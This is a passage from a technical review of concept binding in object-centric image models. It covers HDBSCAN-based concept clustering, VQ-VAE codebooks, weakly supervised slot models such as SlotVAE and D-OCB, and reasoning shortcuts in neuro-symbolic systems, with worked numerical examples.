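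Suppose a block held a single number and seven objects had the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 18, 19 and 20. With k = 2, the core distance is 1 for the middle point of each group of three, 2 for the other points in those groups and 8 for the point at 10. HDBSCAN connects all the points with the shortest possible set of links, whose lengths are 2, 2, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and then removes the links from longest to shortest. Removing the two links of length 8 leaves three pieces: {0, 1, 2}, {18, 19, 20} and {10}. If a cluster must have at least three members, the point at 10 counts as noise. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which uses HDBSCAN to group documents, gives this ability to leave points out as one reason the method is useful.

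The method still has to select either one cluster of seven or two clusters of three. It converts distances into densities, λ = 1/distance, and calculates each cluster's stability by adding up the range of λ over which each member belongs to it. The two small groups appear at λ = 1/8 and dissolve at λ = 1/2, so each member contributes 0.375 and each group scores 1.125. The undivided set lasts from λ = 0 to λ = 1/8 and scores 7 × 0.125 = 0.875. The two groups together score 2.25, so HDBSCAN keeps them instead of the undivided set.

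This selection method is called "excess of mass", and Stammer and colleagues use it too. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) contrasts it with the other standard method, which always takes the smallest clusters in the hierarchy and so divides the data very finely. Stammer and colleagues also let HDBSCAN return a single cluster for a block, which makes sense if the block contains nothing worth dividing. They tried nine values from 5 to 100 for each of the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours k, and selected the best combination using a score that needs no labels.

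Finally, for each cluster, the system stores in the retrieval corpus one prototype, which is the average of the members, and a set of exemplars, which are vectors of actual members. Each entry is a pair (e, v), where e is a vector and v is the concept symbol of its cluster. Fitting the clusters took a few hours on a CPU, including the search for settings, whereas training the encoder took about 108 hours of GPU time. Someone who dislikes the clusters can therefore rebuild the corpus without retraining the encoder.

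### From a vector to a symbol

When a new image arrives, the system compares each block's vector z with all the entries in the corpus for that block and copies the symbol of the nearest one:

c = v_m, where m = argmin_l ‖e_l − z‖.

Here l runs over the entries, ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance, and argmin picks the entry with the smallest distance. Suppose the corpus for a colour block has three entries and a new object's block is (0.25, 0.7). Real blocks are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

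| Stored vector | Symbol | Distance to (0.25, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 9 | √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 10 | √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2 | √(0.65² + 0.60²) = 0.88 |

The second entry is nearest, so the object receives symbol 10. A program that reads the symbols then has no access to the vector (0.25, 0.7) or to the fact that it was also fairly close to the entry for symbol 9.

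Adding exemplars to the corpus can change which symbol an object receives. If (0.2, 0.75) were added as an exemplar of symbol 9, it would be the object's nearest entry, 0.07 away, and the object would receive symbol 9. Several entries per concept describe the shape of a stretched or curved cluster better than one average does. Stammer and colleagues also tried a vote among the nearest entries. With the added exemplar, the three nearest entries have the symbols 9, 10 and 9, so symbol 9 wins with two votes out of three, and the share of votes gives a rough measure of confidence. Voting did not improve accuracy, so the main experiments use the single nearest entry.

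The rule always returns the symbol of the nearest corpus entry, however distant that entry is. HDBSCAN can exclude an unusual vector as noise while building the corpus, but an equally unusual vector in a new image still receives a symbol. For example, if the images used to build the corpus contained nothing orange, an orange object would receive the symbol of another colour, and the symbol alone would not show that the match was poor.

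### Learning the symbols during training

An older approach makes the symbols part of the network. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) in 2017. It keeps a codebook, a table of learned vectors, and replaces each vector z from the encoder with the nearest codebook entry e. A decoder then reconstructs the image from these entries alone.

As with any discrete code, small changes in z usually have no effect on the error, so the encoder can't learn from them. VQ-VAEs get around this with a "straight-through" estimate. They take the gradient, the direction in which e should move to reduce the error, and apply it to z as if the replacement had never happened. The training loss for an image x and its reconstruction x̂ is

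L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²,

where sg means that the training step treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term improves the picture, the second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, and the third keeps the encoder's vector near its entry, with β setting how strongly.

A VQ-VAE for images usually assigns one code to each patch, so its codes describe small pieces of the picture rather than objects. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, applied codebooks to the blocks of the Systematic Binder instead. Each block has its own codebook, typically with 64 entries, which all slots share. After every round of slot attention, the Neural Language of Thought Model replaces each block with the nearest entry in its codebook, and the decoder receives only these entries.

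Wu and colleagues also tested codes for whole slots. On CLEVR-Easy, this version could neither separate the objects nor redraw the image, which supports clustering or coding each block separately.

Wu and colleagues' model needs precautions against codebook collapse, in which training uses only a few entries. It counts how often each entry occurs and moves a rarely used one close to a vector that the encoder has just produced. The codebook must also have more entries than there are real concepts. On flat coloured shapes with 7 colours and 12 shapes, codebooks with fewer than 32 entries did not train well, and the reconstructions were black.

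#### Forcing the Systematic Binder to choose

The Systematic Binder already has a table of prototypes for each block, so Stammer and colleagues tried three ways of getting symbols from it without a second stage.

The simplest way to make the vectors discrete is to train the system as usual and then replace each block with the index of the prototype that has the highest attention score. But each block is a weighted average of the prototypes, and an index records only one of them. Blocks with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 on three prototypes would both get index 1, though they may represent different colours. Nearly identical blocks can also get different indices, as with weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. HDBSCAN avoids both errors because it clusters the finished vectors, regardless of how the prototypes combined to produce them.

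A second variant is designed to prevent the mixing. It divides the scores by a temperature of 0.0001 before the softmax, so that nearly all the weight goes to one prototype from the start of training. This variant learned nothing about the objects. In every run and with every amount of training data, its codes predicted the objects' attributes with 22.92 per cent accuracy on CLEVR-Easy and 36.46 per cent on CLEVR, exactly the scores of blind guessing.

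Stammer and colleagues report the failure without explaining it, but the softmax formula suggests a cause. If two prototypes have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, their weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.502 and 0.498, and a small change in the block shifts weight from one to the other. At a temperature of 0.0001, the gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 100, and the second weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The sensitivity of a weight w to its own score, w(1 − w)/temperature, falls from 0.25 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the encoder gets practically no information about whether another prototype would have been better. A VQ-VAE gets around the same problem with a straight-through estimate, which passes a useful signal to the encoder, but the low-temperature variant has no such mechanism. The transformer decoder can also predict many image tokens from the preceding ones, so it can reduce its error without using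 the blocks.

The third variant starts at a temperature of 1, where learning is easy, and halves it every 50 epochs (passes through the training images). This worked much better, though results varied widely between training runs. Stammer and colleagues suspect that some runs got stuck in poor solutions.

### How much information the symbols keep

To compare the codes, Stammer and colleagues tested how well a decision tree could predict an object's attributes from them. A decision tree classifies by applying a series of simple tests to single entries of the code. They trained one tree each for shape, colour, size and material, averaged the accuracies, and repeated the experiment for three training runs of each system. The number of labelled codes used to train the trees ranged from 20 to 2,000. The results for CLEVR, in per cent, were as follows.

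| Code | 2,000 codes | 200 codes | 50 codes | 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic Binder, continuous | 98.9 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 79.1 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 97.3 | 96.8 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| Systematic Binder, stepwise | 88.9 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Systematic Binder, discretised afterwards | 86.2 | 81.1 | 61.7 | 49.8 |
| Neural Language of Thought Model | 54.1 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 41.5 |
| Systematic Binder, low temperature | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

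With 2,000 codes, the symbols of the Neural Concept Binder are only 1.6 percentage points behind the continuous vectors, despite replacing 2,048 numbers with at most 16 symbols. This is less difficult than the ratio might suggest, because the symbols can carry about 90 bits of information if each of 16 blocks has 50 concepts, while distinguishing the 96 combinations of CLEVR's attributes takes fewer than 7. A few symbols can therefore be enough for this test if the clusters match the right attributes, and the poor results of the other discrete codes indicate that finding such clusters is the difficult part.

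With 20 labelled codes, the symbols do better than the continuous vectors. The gap is larger on CLEVR-Easy, at 94.2 per cent against 64.9. Part of the reason is probably the choice of classifier. Among 2,048 numbers, some will separate 20 training objects by accident, and a tree that splits on one number at a time can easily pick one of these. With 16 symbols there are far fewer accidental patterns. The clustering has also already used many unlabelled images to group the objects, so the tree only has to learn what each group is. Another kind of classifier might make better use of the continuous vectors, so the result doesn't show that they contain less usable information.

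Stammer and colleagues describe the accuracy of their symbols as nearly constant even with 1 per cent of the training codes. This is fair down to 50 codes, but on CLEVR accuracy falls another 6 points between 50 codes and 20. If 20 objects are drawn at random, at least one of the eight colours is missing nearly half the time, and a tree can't learn to predict a colour that is absent from its training data, whatever code is used.

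The low scores of the Neural Language of Thought Model should be treated with some caution. On CLEVR with 2,000 codes, their standard deviation across runs was 18.8 points, and on CLEVR-Easy the average was 84.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues used variants of the CLEVR images with larger objects rather than the originals, and on these the model separated objects about as well as the Systematic Binder in two cases out of three. They also designed the model to generate new scenes from its codes, which the Neural Concept Binder does not attempt.

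#### Changing the parts

Stammer and colleagues then weakened individual parts of their system and repeated the test on CLEVR.

| Version | 2,000 codes | 50 codes | 20 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.3 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| Encoder trained for 100 epochs | 94.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Encoder trained for 50 epochs | 95.2 | 89.1 | 83.5 |
| HDBSCAN with default settings | 97.7 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| k-means in place of HDBSCAN | 97.3 | 87.7 | 73.5 |

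With 2,000 codes, k-means is as good as HDBSCAN, so its clusters contain the same information about the attributes. With 20 codes, it is 15 points worse, probably because k-means divides colours and shapes in more arbitrary places. A tree with plenty of examples can learn that clusters 3, 7 and 12 are all red, but with 20 examples it may never see cluster 12. The comparison with 20 codes is therefore more informative than the one with 2,000 for someone who has to look at clusters and name them.

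Training the encoder for less time also lowers accuracy, but not dramatically. The full training lasted 500 or 600 epochs (the paper gives both figures), and an encoder trained for only 50 still produced better symbols than the discretised Systematic Binder. With 20 codes, its symbols reached 83.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.1 per cent for the continuous vectors of the fully trained encoder.

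Searching for good HDBSCAN settings did not help: with 20 codes, the default settings gave slightly better results, though the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the score they used to choose settings is not the best one, but still recommend a search when nothing is known about suitable values. With 20 codes, storing exemplars as well as prototypes raised accuracy from 87.6 to 88.6 per cent on CLEVR and from 90.5 to 94.2 per cent on CLEVR-Easy.

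### Where the clusters go wrong

HDBSCAN groups similar vectors, and these groups need not match the categories people have words for. In one model trained on CLEVR-Easy, three concepts of block 2 correspond to the three shapes, but a fourth has no clear meaning. In block 8, which encodes colour, concept 8 is ambiguous and concepts 9 and 10 both represent purple. Such splits are common enough that most blocks have up to 20 concepts on CLEVR-Easy and up to 50 on CLEVR, where no attribute except position has more than eight values.

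The three-vector example shows the effect of such a split. Suppose symbols 9 and 10 both mean purple. Their stored vectors, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8), are only 0.22 apart, and a purple object at (0.2, 0.85) lies halfway between them. A small change in lighting could switch the object's symbol from 9 to 10. A program that compares symbols would then treat two purple objects as having different colours, because 9 and 10 differ as much as 9 and 2 do.

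Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this in an odd-one-out task. Each picture contained four flat shapes, and a network had to find the one with a property that none of the others shared. They trained the network on some colours and shapes and tested it on others. Its accuracy was 99.1 per cent with the codebook vectors but 46.8 per cent with only the index numbers, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that the index numbers don't indicate when two codes both mean blue, whereas the two vectors for blue are similar. Accuracy with the continuous vectors of the Systematic Binder was 67.6 per cent, so fixed codes can be better than continuous ones for comparing objects, as long as the network's input shows how similar the codes are. The retrieval corpus of the Neural Concept Binder keeps the stored vectors, so a user can look for near neighbours like 9 and 10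 and merge them.

Position poses a different problem because objects can stand anywhere in a CLEVR scene. The vectors of a position block therefore have no natural gaps, and any boundary that a clustering method draws is arbitrary. Stammer and colleagues examined the blocks that ended up with far more concepts than the rest, and found that some encoded position and others contained nothing relevant. The accuracies above don't reflect this problem because the trees predicted only shape, colour, size and material. Wu and colleagues name the same limitation for their model, whose codes are all discrete, and suggest combining discrete and continuous codes. In the Neural Concept Binder, the continuous vector remains available, and a user who needs only a coarse division, such as left and right, can get one by changing the corpus.

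Stammer and colleagues also built the corpus from images of single objects, partly to make the concepts easier to inspect, but it may have to be used on more complex scenes. When a scene contains several objects, one can hide part of another, and a slot may pick up some of a neighbouring object's colour, so the blocks can differ from the stored examples. If the corpus were built from such scenes, the rule that keeps one slot per image would discard all but one of the objects. Stammer and colleagues say that the attention masks could identify the relevant slots instead, but they did not test a corpus built this way. There is some evidence that the symbols still work in scenes with several objects. A neural network that used them to sort images into three classes was more than 95 per cent accurate even when the class depended on several objects in the same scene.

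## Giving learned concepts human names

Hard binding might give a large grey cube a row of symbols that includes H5. This symbol identifies a cluster of similar vectors in block H, but nothing in the system connects the cluster with the word "large". LinSlot's theorem does not provide the connection either, because it does not determine which block represents size and which represents colour. The names have to come from people, or from a model trained on human writing.

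Researchers have tried four ways of supplying them.

| Source of the names | What people provide | When the name is attached | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels | Every attribute of every object in the training images | During training | Errors in crowded scenes, and no names outside the list |
| Few labels, or pairs | Labels for a small share of the images, or pairs known to share a concept | During training | Some attributes, especially colour, remain unreliable |
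| Descriptions | Structured or ordinary text about the objects | During training, or when a user asks for an object | One slot gets the names of several objects |
| Inspection | A word for each finished cluster | After training | Some clusters match no word |

### A label for every object

The most direct method is to train slot attention to output the names. Locatello and colleagues did this on CLEVR with 70,000 training images and labels for the position, shape, material, colour and size of every object. Their system produces ten slots. One small classifier takes each slot in turn and outputs the attributes and a number between 0 and 1 for whether the slot contains an object. This version has no decoder, so the model learns only from errors in its predicted attributes.

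To compute these errors, the training procedure must know which slot to compare with which object. The slots have no fixed order, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair ten slots with ten objects. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total error without trying them all. If C(i, j) is the error when slot i's prediction is compared with object j's labels, the pairing is

U* = argmin_U Σᵢ C(i, U(i)),

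where U(i) is the object paired with slot i. Images with fewer than ten objects get "no object" entries to fill up the list. Suppose an image contains two objects and the errors are as follows.

| | Red cube | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Slot 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Slot 2 and the red cube have the smallest error, but pairing them leaves slot 1 with the blue sphere, for a total error of 1.0. Pairing slot 1 with the red cube and slot 2 with the blue sphere gives a total of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the algorithm selects that pairing. Training then moves slot 1's output towards "red" and "cube" and slot 2's towards "blue" and "sphere". In the next image, slot 1 may be paired with a sphere, so the names belong to the classifier's outputs, which are the same for all slots.

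Locatello and colleagues scored the system by average precision, which is high when a model finds most of the objects and adds few false ones. An object counted as found only if its shape, colour, size and material were all predicted correctly. The system scored 94.3 per cent when position was ignored, compared with 85.2 for an earlier method that used a much deeper image network. Its predicted positions were far less reliable, so the score fell to 56.0 per cent when they also had to be within 0.5 units of the true position, on axes running from −3 to 3, and to 10.8 per cent at 0.25 units.

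Mistakes became more frequent as scenes contained more objects. The slots separate objects less reliably in crowded scenes, so the classifier may receive a slot that mixes two of them. Running five rounds of slot attention instead of three reduced these errors considerably, even though the model was trained with three.

The main drawback is the number of labels required. With at least three objects per image and four attributes per object, 70,000 images need at least 840,000 labels, not counting positions. For photographs, someone would have to enter them all by hand. The classifier also can't output "striped" unless someone included it in the list of possible labels.

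### Pairs that share a concept

It can be easier to say what two images have in common than to describe each one. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues used such comparisons to train the Interactive Concept Swapping Network, introduced in *Interactive Disentanglement* (2022). The network divides each image's code into parts for different attributes and ties each part to learned prototypes. If two images are known to share a colour, training swaps their colour parts before a decoder redraws both.

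Swapping the colour parts of the codes for a red cube and a red sphere changes nothing if those parts contain only colour, and both pictures come out right. If they also contain traces of shape, the cube's code now includes some of the sphere's shape, the cube is redrawn incorrectly, and training reduces those traces.

The pairs determine which part of the code is "colour", so the attribute has a name from the start. The individual concepts don't have names, so someone still has to look at examples to find out that a certain prototype stands for red. If all pairs that share a colour also share a shape, swapping cannot separate the two attributes. The experiments used Elementary Concept Reasoning, a new set of images of geometric objects. The network has no slots, so it helps name attributes but does not separate several objects.

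### Labels for a few per cent of the images

Two papers from 2026 combine slots with a small number of labels. The earlier one, from May, is by Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*. Their SlotVAE passes each slot through six small networks, one each for position, presence, shape, colour, size and material. Each network writes to its own segment of the code, and a further network predicts the concept from that segment. A decoder redraws the image from the codes. The training loss is

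L = L(image) + βL(KL) + δL(concepts) + λL(position) + γL(presence),

where the KL term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution, as in other variational autoencoders. All images contribute to the first two terms, but only labelled images contribute to the other three, after the Hungarian algorithm has paired slots with objects. The segments resemble the blocks of the Systematic Binder, except that the labels decide in advance which segment is for colour.

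With 700 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images labelled (1 per cent), the model was 88.1 per cent accurate on size, 83.6 on material, 71.4 on shape and 21.8 on colour. Guessing would give 50, 50, 33 and 12.5 per cent, respectively. Colour accuracy rose to 44.5 per cent with 5 per cent of the images labelled, 78.7 with 15 per cent and 91.4 with all of them.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties need few labels and surface properties need many, but material is a surface property and the model learned it about as well as size. A shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the weaker result for colour, since 700 images contain at least 2,100 objects, or about 260 of each colour. Colour has more values than the other attributes, which makes it harder to guess, but no experiment in the paper separates this from other causes.

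The model names all four attributes of an object correctly less often than it names any one of them. If errors in the four attributes were independent, all four names would be right for 11 per cent of objects with 1 per cent of the labels, 61 per cent of objects with 15 per cent of the labels, and 81 per cent of objects with all the labels. With 1 per cent of the labels, the model was also only 65.9 per cent accurate on whether a slot contained an object.

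#### The second version

The August paper, by Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, has the same three authors and the same basic design. It extends the May model in substance, although it doesn't cite the May paper or present itself as a continuation. The new system, called D-OCB, makes three main changes:

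- The May model learns how much random noise to add to each code, which can differ from image to image. D-OCB sets one noise level per concept category at the start and keeps it fixed, so that the decoder can't use the noise to store details of the image.
- A new term in the loss penalises correlations between the segments for different attributes, such as shape and colour.
- The segments change size during training. After 30 epochs, the system begins moving dimensions from attributes it predicts well to those that lag behind, eight at a time.

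D-OCB can also use DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels, instead of a small network trained from scratch. The table gives percentage accuracy on CLEVR, with the May averages calculated from the four separate scores.

| Labelled images | Measure | SlotVAE (May) | D-OCB, small network | D-OCB, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Colour | 21.8 | 28.2 | 36.7 |
| 1 per cent | Average of four attributes | 66.2 | 63.8 | 77.1 |
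| 15 per cent | Colour | 78.7 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| 15 per cent | Average of four attributes | 88.6 | 90.1 | 93.8 |

With a small image network, the new version's average is slightly lower than the old one's with 1 per cent of the labels and slightly higher with 15 per cent. Most of the gain at 1 per cent comes from the pretrained network. The August paper reports a much larger advantage because its slot-based baseline with a learned noise level averaged only 75.8 per cent with 15 per cent of the labels, while the similar May model had reached 88.6 per cent. The two papers may have used different settings, so the small differences in the table are only a rough guide, but they make a large improvement from the three changes unlikely.

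#### Skin lesions

Both papers also report tests on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. With 1 per cent of the labels, the best version of SlotVAE classified 67.7 per cent of the photographs correctly. Labelling every photograph "mole" would be about as accurate, because about two thirds of the photographs in HAM10000 show ordinary moles.

A follow-up test supports this suspicion. Tiwari and colleagues trained other programs to recognise malignant lesions from the model's outputs and measured the F1 score, which is 1 when a program finds every malignant lesion without false alarms and 0 when it finds none. The F1 scores were below 0.16 with two slots and 1 per cent of the labels.

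The May paper's most prominent claim is that SlotVAE, trained at 1 per cent supervision, transferred better than DINOv2. Without further training, it separated malignant from benign lesions in a different collection with 74.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.5 per cent for DINOv2. However, DINOv2 was more accurate at all four higher levels of supervision, and SlotVAE's own transfer accuracy was lower at each of those levels than at 1 per cent. One favourable result out of five is weak evidence that the approach generalises better.

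The August paper compares D-OCB with the older kind of model on diagnostic rules, but it uses accuracy for D-OCB and F1 scores, converted to percentages, for the older model. One rule, "melanoma on the back", is false for most patients, so a program that always answers "no" has high accuracy and an F1 score of 0. D-OCB's score of 92.5 per cent on this rule, with 1 per cent of the labels, therefore can't be compared with the baseline's 0.

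Slots may not be much use for these photographs, because each contains a single lesion. In the May paper, only one model learned the melanoma rule well. It encodes the whole image as a single vector, and it needed 75 per cent of the labels. The slot models were usually poor at predicting where on the body the lesion was, which is not a property of any one region of the photograph.

### Names from descriptions

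In *Neural Slot Interpreters*, Dedhia and Jha (2024) object to the rule that each slot must match exactly one object. They argue that in photographs this rule forces the model to learn a very specialised slot for every item in the scene. Their system, the Neural Slot Interpreter, receives a structured description of each image, with one entry per object. On CLEVR scenes, an entry lists the object's colour, shape, material, size and position. On COCO photographs, it lists only the object's category, such as "chair", and a bounding box.

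One network turns each entry into a vector p, and slot attention on DINO features turns the image into slots, which another network maps to vectors y of the same length. The system assigns every entry to the slot with the highest dot product and adds up these values:

S = Σₙ maxₖ (yₖ · pₙ),

where n runs over the entries and k over the slots. Suppose the entry "red cube" scores 3.0 with slot 1 and 1.0 with slot 2, and "blue sphere" scores 0.5 and 2.0. The total for this description is 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0. If the description of another image scores 2.2 with the same slots, a softmax over the two totals gives the correct description a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e²·²) = 0.94. Training raises this probability across batches of 128 images and descriptions, together with the accuracy of the reconstruction. It needs to know which description belongs to which image but not which entry belongs to which slot.

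To see how this affects the slots themselves, Dedhia and Jha measured how well the slots segmented the objects. The table shows the foreground ARI in per cent.

| Images | No names | One object per slot | Neural Slot Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Tex | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| MOVi-C | 65.5 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| COCO | 40.1 | 32.2 | 44.2 |

On rendered scenes, the three methods perform similarly. On photographs, pairing each slot with one object gave worse segmentation than using no names, so the method of Locatello and colleagues may not transfer well from CLEVR to photographs. The advantage of the Neural Slot Interpreter over the other two is less certain. It used 15 slots on COCO, whereas the other methods trained with 93 and used 30 for testing. In a separate experiment, its segmentation was best at about 15 slots and declined slowly as more were added, so part of the difference may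 be due to the number of slots.

When Dedhia and Jha removed the categories from the COCO descriptions, segmentation quality barely fell, but it fell more steeply when they removed the bounding boxes. The descriptions therefore improve segmentation mostly by giving the objects' locations rather than their names.

The flexible assignment can put several objects in one slot, which is a drawback for concept binding. In one photograph, several bowls and a spoon shared a slot, so a user who wanted to correct the colour of one bowl would find no code for that bowl alone. The system is also biased towards categories over individual objects, and on COCO its masks matched regions of one category better than they matched single objects. Names attach to whole slots, so colour cannot be named separately unless another component represents it.

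Descriptions are also expensive, and Dedhia and Jha call this the main limitation of their method. They report that results on COCO remained strong with 10 per cent of the training data, or about 10,000 photographs. When the slots were used to classify CLEVR scenes, 100 descriptions gave accuracy within 3 percentage points of that from the full set.

Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues' *Ctrl-O* (2025) instead conditions slots on language, so a user can ask for "the dog on the left" and get a slot for it. Training doesn't require outlines of the objects. Because the name comes before the slot, there is no need to work out what to call a finished slot. But the slot may not contain the object the user asked for, and even if it does, the user still doesn't know which of its numbers encode the dog's colour.

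### Naming finished clusters

With the Neural Concept Binder, people name concepts after the model has learned them. For example, a person looks at the objects that received H5, sees that they are all large, and names the concept "large". Nobody has to label training images, and the names can be in any language and as detailed as the clusters allow.

The amount of naming work depends on the number of clusters. A CLEVR-Easy model with 8 blocks of up to 20 concepts each could have up to 160 concepts, and a CLEVR model with 16 blocks of up to 50 could have up to 800. The person naming them can skip blocks that encode position or have no useful content. For comparison, labelling 1 per cent of CLEVR for SlotVAE takes at least 8,400 attribute labels.

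A few labelled objects can help name the clusters. The decision trees that Stammer and colleagues trained on their symbols in effect name clusters automatically, and on CLEVR they averaged 88.6 per cent over the four attributes with 20 labelled objects. SlotVAE averaged 66.2 per cent with 700 labelled images. The comparison is loose, because the Neural Concept Binder built its clusters from images of single objects, while SlotVAE had to find up to ten objects in each scene. Still, it suggests that grouping objects before naming the groups can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

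A person deciding whether to name a cluster "large" should look at a random sample of its members, because those closest to the cluster's average are likely to be its clearest cases. If all 20 members of a random sample are large, the person can be 95 per cent confident that more than 86 per cent of the cluster is large, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To be equally confident that more than 99 per cent is large, the person would need a sample of about 300, all of them large.

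Even a cluster without exceptions can get the wrong name if two attributes are correlated. In CLEVR, size and material are independent, so the chance that 20 random large objects are all metal is less than one in a million. If 90 per cent of the large objects in another set were metal, the chance would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and a person who saw such a sample might call the cluster "metal". Testing whether small metal objects or large rubber ones receive H5 is a more efficient way to find this mistake than looking at more typical members.

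Some clusters, such as the ambiguous colour cluster in the CLEVR-Easy model, have no name that is correct for all their members, and fixing this requires changing the cluster.

### Right answers from wrong names

When a system uses its concepts to solve a task, good answers are not reliable evidence that the concepts' names are right. Tiwari and colleagues gave SlotVAE's outputs to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules, along with example images that did or did not satisfy a rule. Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" from the outputs of the 1 per cent model, even though that model was wrong about colour nearly four times in five.

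With 15 per cent of the labels, Popper had a perfect F1 score on three kinds of rule, although the colours were still wrong about one time in five. Even the correct rule would misclassify some images given wrong colours, so the perfect score probably means that Popper identified the right rule, not that the system classified every image correctly.

A more serious problem arises when the system learns its concepts from the answers. Marconato, Teso and colleagues analysed this problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), defining reasoning shortcuts as unintended solutions in which a model achieves high accuracy using concepts that lack their intended meaning.

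Suppose each image contains two objects, each red or blue, and a network must say whether their colours match. The network has to learn to name each object's colour, and a rule fixed in advance compares the two names. Its only training labels are "same" and "different". The network could name the two colours in four ways.

| Name given to red objects | Name given to blue objects | Answers correct? |
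|---|---|---|
| "red" | "blue" | Always |
| "blue" | "red" | Always |
| "red" | "red" | Only when the colours match |
| "blue" | "blue" | Only when the colours match |

The network in the second row labels every red object blue and every blue object red, yet it never gives a wrong answer, so further training on the same task will not correct the labels. With eight colours, all 8! = 40,320 ways of assigning the names give perfect answers, but only one is right.

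More generally, let c be the true concepts in an image, β the fixed rule, and α a function that describes how the network replaces true concepts with its own. The network is correct on the training data if

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data.

There is no shortcut of this kind if the only α that satisfies this condition is the one that leaves every concept unchanged. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts exist depends on the rule, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. The colour example illustrates all four.

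If the same network must also answer whether the image contains a red object, the swapped names no longer satisfy the rules, and only the correct names do. With eight colours, this second task fixes the name of red but still leaves 7! = 5,040 ways to name the others.

The condition applies only to combinations that occur in the training data. If every training image contained two objects of the same colour, the answer would always be "same" and all four rows of the table would be equally good.

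One way to change the objective is to add concept labels. In the example, a single labelled red object rules out the swap. With eight colours, labelled examples of seven are needed, which leaves only one name for the eighth. Requiring the network to redraw the image helps less. It rules out giving both colours the same name, since the decoder could not tell them apart, but it still allows the swap, because the decoder can easily learn to paint red whenever it receives "blue".

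The architecture matters most for concept binding. The table applies to a network that names each object separately and in the same way, as a slot model does. A network that processes the whole scene at once could output "red, red" for any matching pair and "red, blue" for any other, whatever the actual colours. There are four possible scenes, and for each, two outputs lead to the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 solutions fit the training data instead of 2. Separating the objects therefore eliminates 14 of the 15 shortcuts, but not the one that swaps the names.

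In concept bottleneck models, the network usually learns the rule as well. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extended the analysis to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). For example, if the task is to decide whether an image contains a red object, a fixed rule gives the right answers only when the concepts are named correctly. A network that learns the rule can swap the names "red" and "blue" and learn the rule "contains a blue object", which gives the same answers. Bortolotti and colleagues derive conditions under which both the concepts and the rule can be recovered, but in their experiments existing methods often failed to meet them, even with several remedies combined.

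Systems that fix their concepts before training on the task are less exposed to this problem. The Neural Concept Binder forms its clusters from images alone, so the task's answers cannot distort them, though a person can still misname them. D-OCB learns its concepts from labels and reconstruction, then passes them to a separate reasoning program. Tiwari and colleagues tested it on CLEVR-Hans3, a three-class dataset whose training images contain confounders. With DINO and labels for 5 per cent of the images, D-OCB reached 98.2 per cent accuracy on the training distribution and 97.0 per cent on test images without the confounders. An ordinary image network fell from 100 to 70.3 per cent.

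Two other results in the same comparison limit what one can conclude from this. Other logic-based systems that used all the concept labels also scored about 97 per cent on the test images, so keeping the stages separate is not the only way to avoid the confounder. With a small image network and 1 per cent of the labels, D-OCB's accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between the two sets, but it was only about 35 per cent, where guessing gives 33. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has learned too little to be affected by the confounder.

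### Labels made by other models

Human labels can prevent shortcuts but are expensive, so a vision-language model could supply the labels instead. It can label whether a photograph shows a black wing or a bone spur, and a concept bottleneck model can then train on those labels instead of an expert's. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues examined several such systems in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

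They found that the machine-made labels can differ considerably from expert annotations, depending on the task, and that concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality. These measures can diverge when a concept is rare. If 5 per cent of birds in a collection have a crest, a model that never reports a crest is 95 per cent accurate on that concept without having learned to detect it. They can also diverge because of leakage, which concept accuracy does not measure.

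Errors in machine-made labels are also unlikely to be random. If a vision-language model tends to label a crest as present whenever it recognises a cardinal, even when the crest is hidden, a network trained on those labels will learn a "crest" concept that detects cardinals instead. Checking the network against more labels from the same model would not reveal the error, because those labels would share it. Finding it would require expert labels for a sample of birds that includes cardinals with hidden crests and crested birds of other species.

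## Inspecting and editing the stored concepts

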